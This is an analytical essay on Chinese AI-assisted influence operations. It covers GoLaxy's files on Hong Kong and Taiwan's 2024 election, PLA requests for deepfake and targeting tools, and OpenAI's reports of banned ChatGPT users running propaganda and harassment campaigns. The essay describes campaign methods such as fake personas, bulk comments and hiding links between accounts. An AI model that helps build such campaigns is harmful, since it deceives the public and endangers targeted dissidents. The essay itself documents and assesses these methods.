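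The team's list of targets was much shorter, with more than 3,000 main participants and over 100 opinion leaders. One version of the speech gives these figures for the security law alone, while the other gives the same figures for both the law and a planned visit to Taiwan by Mike Pompeo, then US secretary of state.

It is less clear what GoLaxy did to these people. Goldstein and Benson write that it went after them with an "army of fake profiles". The speaker says that the system finds its targets and then quickly counters their false claims, but gives no example or number of posts. An undated slide deck on "next steps" proposes building up a batch of accounts for Hong Kong's Legislative Council election. To split the opposition, these accounts would reply to anti-China accounts with "rational" comments written by people with the help of algorithms. The slides do not show whether anyone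 carried out the plan.

According to the Times, GoLaxy also tried to spread Elon Musk's praise of China's pandemic policies through fake Facebook accounts, to rebut Western criticism and build support for "Zero Covid". In the speech, Musk's remarks are an example of using the other side's words against it. The Times says the effort doesn't seem to have made much difference, since public opposition eventually forced Beijing to drop the policy. But this is a poor test, because China blocks Facebook and the posts could hardly have reached most of the people whose opposition mattered.

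### Taiwan's 2024 election

The best-documented case is a weekly report on Taiwanese online opinion that GoLaxy dated December 1, 2023, six weeks before Taiwan's presidential election. The company counted 634,448 items, most of them likes, shares and other interactions rather than posts. It also analyzed the three main candidates' campaigns in detail, including defections from the smallest party and an argument over whether to let mainland students work in Taiwan.

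The report ends with four recommendations. Three are about watching events and preparing for them, including for a victory by the Democratic Progressive Party, which Beijing regards as pro-independence. The fourth is to mobilize a "net army" (网军) against the party's claims that its main rival was selling out Taiwan and that a trade agreement with the mainland meant submission. Goldstein and Benson translate this as a recommendation to deploy "bot networks", but the Chinese term also covers human commenters, and the report doesn't mention the Smart Propaganda System.

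This is strong evidence that GoLaxy recommended covert action in an election, but it doesn't establish that anybody followed the advice. The Times could not tell from the files whether GoLaxy used its system to generate and distribute targeted propaganda automatically, and former officials and experts disagreed about whether the effort worked. The Democratic Progressive Party kept the presidency but came out of the election weaker.

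Some later coverage omitted these distinctions. The Taipei Times (2026), citing Japan's Yomiuri Shimbun, treated the files as proof that Beijing had already run large AI-driven campaigns against both places. It also called the 2024 vote a local election.

### Profiles of Americans

GoLaxy claimed to have profiles of 117 members of the US Congress. The Times describes them as "current and former" members, while Defense One, relying on the researchers' assessment, writes of at least 117 "sitting" lawmakers. The Times's wording is probably safer because its reporters reviewed the files themselves. All the representatives listed were Republicans, though the newspaper thought the company had probably collected information on Democrats too. GoLaxy also tracked more than 2,000 other political and public figures and 4,000 right-wing influencers and Trump supporters.

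The files don't show how detailed the profiles were or what GoLaxy did with them. The March 2024 specification gives some idea of a possible use, as it includes a template for following the US presidential election. The template has pages on candidates' careers, families, statements, donors and chances in swing states. Much of the data would come from ABC News, the Federal Election Commission and polling sites. Campaign promises involving China would appear in red.

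GoLaxy told the Times that its products relied mainly on open-source data and that it did not specially collect data on US officials. The template supports the claim about open-source data but casts doubt on the claim about US officials. The specification's main functions are searching, monitoring, analysis and reporting, not posting. Former US officials said they had seen no evidence of a GoLaxy influence operation in the United States.

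### The dispute over "operational"

Goldstein and Benson wrote in their essay that this kind of AI-driven propaganda "is operational" and that GoLaxy had already deployed its technology in Hong Kong and Taiwan. In Vanderbilt University's *AI propaganda has arrived; Vanderbilt experts call for action* (2025), Benson said the discovery showed that the old limits of cost, scale and labor "no longer apply". The university was more cautious, writing that GoLaxy had "apparently" deployed such campaigns.

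GoLaxy denied having a bot network or psychological profiling tools, and denied doing any work on Hong Kong or elections. These denials are hard to believe because its own team claimed to have several hundred bot accounts, and the company's name is on the Taiwan report.

But the essay also claims too much. Its most alarming passage describes AI personas that appear to converse with a target and adapt as they go, though it then acknowledges that the documents contain no specific examples of such conversations.

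The company's papers repeatedly describe the limits that Benson thought had disappeared. The team told the academy's leaders that it had no state project funding yet and had taken only "the first step of a long march". A work plan for 2021 assigns 23 people to the project, only one of them to raising accounts, and leaves identifying the system's core users to 2022 and 2023. According to a scheduling note from November 2020, the team had too few internet addresses to automate likes and follows faster. Ohlberg likewise found that GoLaxy had trouble creating personas on Facebook and was short of money. She reports that the fake accounts identified in the files were at an early stage and that fully autonomous systems still seemed to be largely in testing.

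GoLaxy's speaker boasts that the system has "produced certain political effects in relevant state departments". These are Chinese departments, so the speaker is claiming that the system impressed officials, not that it changed opinion in Hong Kong or anywhere else.

The team very likely built a partly working system and used some fake accounts. The evidence for large-scale, automated and individually tailored persuasion is weak. James Mulvenon, an analyst of Chinese information operations, considers GoLaxy "incredibly important" because of its ties to the security services and the military, but he also asks whether it can do what it promises.

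### What could have used newer language models

Much of the activity that made GoLaxy famous predates ChatGPT. The Hong Kong work, the speeches and the scheduling note date from around 2020, and China abandoned "Zero Covid" in December 2022, within days of ChatGPT's release. The text tools described in the speeches must therefore have used earlier language technology, which could reword a post but was much worse at sustaining a conversation.

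The Taiwan report and the 2024 specification came late enough that GoLaxy could have used newer models, but neither document mentions them. The Taiwan report contains a typo, 亚纶 (*yalun*, meaningless here) for 言论 (*yanlun*, "remarks"), which suggests that a person typed at least part of it. The specification relies on text recognition, speech recognition and software that classifies the tone of a post.

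GoLaxy's use of DeepSeek is a separate, later development. DeepSeek released R1, the model Goldstein and Benson name, in January 2025, ten months after the specification. The Record describes DeepSeek as the model behind the company's fake personas, but the Times's source for GoLaxy's adoption of DeepSeek is the company's website, and it concerns the public-facing platform, not the Smart Propaganda System. Ohlberg reports that GoLaxy claims DeepSeek has made its opinion monitoring more effective.

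## How far generative AI has been used in Chinese influence operations

PLA authors have described AI-run bots, and AI-written posts from China have turned up on X. It is tempting to conclude that the PLA is running AI-driven campaigns and that they work. That conclusion requires five things to be true:

1. The PLA is able to use generative AI for influence operations.
2. It has bought or built tools for the purpose.
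3. Chinese operators have used generative AI in real operations.
4. Those operators belonged to the military or worked for it.
5. The operations changed what people thought.

There is strong evidence that the PLA is able to use generative AI in influence operations and that some Chinese operators have done so. The evidence on military purchases of the technology is partial, and there is weak evidence that the military was involved in these operations or that they changed people's opinions.

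### Ability

Even in April 2023, the lag of two to three years that worried Zhou Zhongyuan's group didn't mean the PLA couldn't use generative AI. Beauchamp-Mustafaga told the US congressional commission in February 2024 that the PLA did not need the best models, and that the original ChatGPT would be "more than adequate" for its basic needs. The PLA could also use other countries' models, such as Falcon or the leaked version of Meta's LLaMA, or get around OpenAI's restrictions on users in China.

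Chinese models have improved a great deal since then. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, February 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), described China as competitive in language models but still behind the United States at the frontier. As of late 2026, the gap is a matter of months, and the best models that anyone can download and run privately are Chinese. Chinese models can easily write a short, angry comment in decent English.

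Better models matter most for targeting countries where China had few capable linguists. Beauchamp-Mustafaga (2026) argues in *Implications of Chinese Influence Operations for South Korea and the US-ROK Alliance* that Beijing can probably now expand its operations beyond Taiwan and the United States and improve its work against "second-tier" targets such as South Korea, Japan and the Philippines. Some PLA researchers have relevant skills. Zhao Tianrui, a foreign-language specialist at the National University of Defense Technology, published a series of papers on Korean-language computing between 2021 and 2025, including one on using a language model to classify the emotional tone of Korean text. Such research could help tailor messages, but it also has many other uses.

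### What the PLA has asked for and bought

Recorded Future concluded in June 2025 that the PLA had "likely procured" generative AI for intelligence work. The company examined patents, procurement records, academic papers and contractors' announcements. In one project, researchers from the Academy of Military Sciences and other institutions adapted one of Meta's Llama models to analyze publicly available information. A Chinese defense contractor also claimed to have given the PLA a DeepSeek-based model for the same kind of work. Recorded Future relied on that claim when it judged that the PLA was probably using DeepSeek for intelligence. It did not check the technical claims, and it warned that sellers have a reason to exaggerate.

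Intelligence analysis overlaps with the early stages of an influence operation, since both involve finding out what a foreign public is arguing about and whose opinions matter. A model that summarizes Taiwanese forums for an analyst could also draft replies to the posts. But an influence operation also needs fake accounts, a way to post from them without getting caught, and officials willing to approve the messages. Recorded Future's findings are therefore better evidence of the PLA's ability than of any purchase of influence tools.

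The CSET study comes closer. Probasco and her coauthors collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, mostly to attract companies outside the traditional defense industry. Several concerned the cognitive domain:

- An "intelligent deepfake system" would gather video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages into a "fake sample library". Users could search the library, swap faces and heads in videos, and generate artificial scenes with sound.
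- A system built on a language model would collect "cognitive domain information" from across the internet and analyze the targets of cognitive domain operations in depth.
- A simulation platform would map online communities and show how information spreads through them, how opinion shifts and how an influence campaign unfolds.
- Another platform would simulate social engineering, the manipulation of people into revealing secrets or weakening security.

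Some of the forgery tools seem to be for use inside China. One request was for portable deepfake systems in Tibet, and another combined such systems with translating loudspeakers and public-address drones. The PLA also wanted to detect forgeries, and one request was for four detection models and three sets of test data.

These documents are much better evidence of intent than articles in PLA Daily, because an organization that requests bids has started looking for a supplier. They also fit the military authors' ideas about forged leaders and user profiles. However, Probasco and colleagues say the requests do not show whether anyone delivered a workable system or whether the PLA adopted it. Many had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were experiments. Outsiders cannot easily check the findings because the requests are no longer online and the researchers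 withheld citations to individual documents.

The researchers write that the PLA asked for systems to automate content production and tailor disinformation to particular audiences. But the individual requests they describe are for forging, detecting, collecting and simulating. None is clearly for the product that the 2023 articles discuss most, a language model that writes and posts as hundreds of invented people.

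Completed purchases are harder to connect to influence work. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* counts 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded to 1,560 organizations in the same two years. The Jamestown Foundation lists private companies that won PLA contracts involving DeepSeek. Both sources show that the PLA buys AI widely, but not that it bought tools for influencing foreigners. Taiwan alleges more specifically that the PLA's Cyberspace Force helped order bot software, but the press account of this allegation cites no contracts.

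### Early cases

Chinese operators began using generative AI within months of ChatGPT's release. Microsoft reported in September 2023 that suspected Chinese accounts had been posting AI-generated images since about March, and that these images drew more engagement from real users than earlier material. In December, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute exposed "Shadow Play", a pro-China network on YouTube that used AI-generated voices and attracted an unusually large audience. In January 2024, Taiwanese officials accused China's Ministry of State Security of making videos with artificial voices and fake hosts to attack President Tsai Ing-wen. The videos reportedly got little attention.

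In April 2024 Microsoft described a campaign in South Korea by the Spamouflage network. The network posted hundreds of messages in Korean, on local and global sites, to amplify protests against Japan's release of wastewater from the Fukushima nuclear plant. Microsoft also found that the network had started using AI-generated photos. In August 2023 Meta had linked Spamouflage to people associated with Chinese law enforcement, and Beauchamp-Mustafaga identifies it with the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police.

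### "Cyber special operations"

The most detailed account of generative AI use in Chinese influence operations is OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026). OpenAI had banned a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who mostly wanted help editing status reports on "cyber special operations", meaning covert campaigns against critics of the Chinese Communist Party at home and abroad.

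In mid-October 2025 this user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who had criticized human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia and who soon afterwards became prime minister. The plan included posting negative comments, sending Japanese politicians complaints from fake foreign residents, accusing her of far-right sympathies, and stirring up anger about American tariffs to distract attention from China. ChatGPT refused. Two weeks later the user asked it to polish a status report, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

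OpenAI's investigators searched for a hashtag mentioned in the report, roughly "right-wing symbiont" in English, and found it on X, the blogging service Blogspot and the Japanese art site Pixiv, alongside memes about Takaichi. None of the material appeared to come from OpenAI's models, but one Pixiv user had labeled four of five cartoons as AI-generated. A YouTube video from the campaign had at most four views, and the most popular meme on Pixiv had 108. According to the ChatGPT user's report, platforms removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts in the first few days.

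The user claimed that 300 people in one province worked on influence operations, and mentioned similar teams elsewhere. Ben Nimmo, an OpenAI investigator, called the operations "large scale, resource intensive and sustained", according to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026). The teams reportedly used AI for monitoring, profiling, translation, writing and internal paperwork, and had tried the Chinese models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 on their own machines. OpenAI could not confirm this. If it is true, AI was helping a large workforce rather than replacing it, much as Ohlberg found with the commercial products.

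### The two campaigns OpenAI exposed in June 2026

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of banned ChatGPT accounts, both probably run from China. The users wrote their prompts in simplified Chinese and connected through VPNs.

OpenAI called one group "Data Center Bandwagon". Its operators posed as Americans of various backgrounds and asked ChatGPT for short English comments and images blaming data centers and AI for higher electricity bills. For example, they gave it a regional newspaper's report on a power grid operator's auction prices and asked for comic strips about the report. Accounts on X that were probably fake posted the results with links to real news stories and hashtags such as #capacityauction.

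The same users also targeted Chinese people living abroad. They asked ChatGPT for insults aimed at Li Ying, a dissident known online as "Teacher Li", but it refused to write personal attacks on him. They also invented Chinese immigrants in the United States, including students, mothers and clerks, who would write to a YouTuber as fans. Their messages would encourage the YouTuber, a former Chinese police officer living in the United States, to talk about America's "dark side". OpenAI considered this a new tactic. The message would come from a real person with an audience, which fake accounts usually lack.

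Many of the group's requests were for office work, such as code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms, and help cleaning up lists of usernames and links. A work report on Facebook discussed building trustworthy personas around daily life, keeping backup accounts, buying advertisements, and separating accounts so the platform would not notice they were connected. GoLaxy's papers describe similar methods.

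OpenAI thinks the operators were probably a social media team at a private Chinese technology company working for provincial government clients. It did not name the company or the clients.

The other group, "Tech and Tariffs", asked for comments and cartoons accusing the United States of trying to dominate world technology. The users specified that the cartoons should show President Trump and leave out Xi Jinping. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese propagandists stoking dissent over Trump tariffs, data centres* (2026), a Reuters story, describes one cartoon in which Trump swings a hammer at a wall labeled "Global Future" and another in which he saws through the ladder he is standing on.

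They also asked for comments in bulk, with short character limits and a colloquial tone. They wanted text in English, simplified Chinese, Italian and Japanese, and in traditional characters for Taiwanese readers. Some of the material attacked Israel, repeated antisemitic claims or harassed dissidents. One user asked ChatGPT to design a system that would automatically collect "harmful" posts by "key persons" and send out warnings. ChatGPT gave general advice on storing data but not on collecting it.

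These users made requests that resembled police work, asking for risk assessments of protests, school bullying, petitioners and crowd movements in Shanghai. One called the accounts a "water army". OpenAI concluded that the users were likely supporting the party's interests but could not establish which institution they belonged to.

OpenAI also connected the tariff group to X accounts that falsely claimed ChatGPT had leaked their data. The company's models apparently did not generate those claims. OpenAI made the connection because these accounts repeatedly amplified the group's X accounts and reposted a message that ChatGPT had generated for the group. Once, accounts from both networks quoted the same stranger's post within hours of each other. One account had also posted images used earlier by "Nine-emdash Line", an operation covered in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025).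 OpenAI did not consider this enough to prove that the same people were responsible.

Neither campaign appears to have reached many people. Most of the posts OpenAI found had little or no visible engagement, and the company saw no sign that the data center material had spread beyond the operation's own activity. It placed the tariff campaign in the lowest of six categories on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far an operation spreads. That category covers activity that stays on one platform and doesn't reach a wider audience.

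OpenAI has an interest in this subject because it depends on new data centers and the second network attacked it directly. Its account of what the users typed is strong evidence, since it could read their prompts and match the answers to public posts. Its view that the campaigns served Beijing's strategy for AI is more speculative. The Chinese embassy in Washington told Reuters that it was not familiar with the research and opposed "groundless attacks or smears against China".

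### Why a Chinese origin does not identify the army

Simplified characters, a VPN and pro-China messages may suggest that an operator is in China, but they don't identify the operator's employer. The PLA, the propaganda department, the foreign ministry, the internet regulator, the police, the civilian spy agency and the United Front Work Department all have reasons to influence foreigners online. Contractors make identification even harder, because one company can serve several of these bodies with the same staff and software.

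When investigators of the cases above could suggest which institution was responsible, they pointed to the police, the Ministry of State Security or a private company with provincial government clients. They did not trace any of the AI-generated material to a PLA unit. In February 2024, Beauchamp-Mustafaga found "no direct evidence" that the PLA had adopted generative AI for online influence operations. He suggested that open sources might not show its use, that the PLA might be slow to adopt it, or that the PLA might have decided it wasn't worth pursuing.

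More evidence is now available, mainly on procurement. The requests in the CSET study show that parts of the PLA wanted forgery and targeting tools, which makes it less likely that the PLA lost interest, but they do not document a military operation using such tools. Beauchamp-Mustafaga's February 2026 paper describes the PLA's interest in influencing South Korea, but the AI-assisted campaign it describes is by Spamouflage, which he attributes to the police.

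In his earlier testimony, he assumed that the PLA was relatively good at covert influence, partly because outsiders had so rarely attributed operations to it. He may be right, but the rarity of attributions alone is poor evidence of skill, because they would also be rare if the PLA ran few such operations.

### What AI companies cannot see

OpenAI can read its users' prompts, but a social media platform usually sees only the finished post and the account that posted it. If an operator runs DeepSeek or Qwen on an office computer, no foreign AI company has a record of the prompts. The publicly known cases are therefore heavily skewed toward operators who used American services, who may be a careless or unusual minority.

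In the "cyber special operations" case, OpenAI learned about the locally run Chinese models only because someone used ChatGPT to edit reports about them. Use of such models can otherwise stay hidden. OpenAI says it cannot tell why the operators in the June cases chose an American model when the police strategy emphasized Chinese ones. Its cases prove that Chinese operators use generative AI, but they can't be used to estimate how many do so or how much of China's propaganda is now AI-generated.

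### Views, likes and persuasion

Engagement figures count views, likes and shares, but these may come from fake accounts, and real people may share a post to mock it. To measure persuasion, researchers would have to compare the opinions of people who saw the material with those of similar people who did not. The company reports on these operations contain no such comparison.

Very low engagement figures are still informative, because a video with four views cannot have changed many minds. The police-linked user reported that one unit had made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, and that fewer than 150 of those posts, about 0.3 percent, received more than 300 shares or comments. Some of those shares and comments could have come from the operation's own accounts.

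High view counts are harder to interpret, and AI may have little to do with them. In a Russian case in the same February report, OpenAI found that a user had generated seven posts with a single prompt, and that different X accounts had published six of them. The most viewed post, from an account with over 600,000 followers, got more than 150,000 views, while the least viewed, from an account with 827 followers, got 57. Since the posts came from the same batch, audience size probably mattered far more than the machine-written text.

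Persuasion is also the wrong test for operations meant to silence people. The police-linked user described filing false complaints against dissidents' accounts, threatening them, and spreading a fake obituary for one of them. The reports claimed that some targets had lost followers, posted less or given up altogether. OpenAI could not verify all of this, but it found that X had restricted the account of one target, Hui Bo, and that searches showed several impostors using his name and picture instead. OpenAI's *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense* argues that anyone who still judges Chinese operations by likes and retweets is "missing the point". That criticism is fair for harassment, but it doesn't show that the cartoons about tariffs were persuasive.

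China's continued spending on these operations is also weak evidence that they change opinions. Beauchamp-Mustafaga thinks Beijing probably considers them worthwhile, perhaps because its open propaganda is so badly received that anything covert seems like an improvement. But he suggests that officials may be wasting money on ineffective campaigns to show Xi Jinping that they are working toward his goals.
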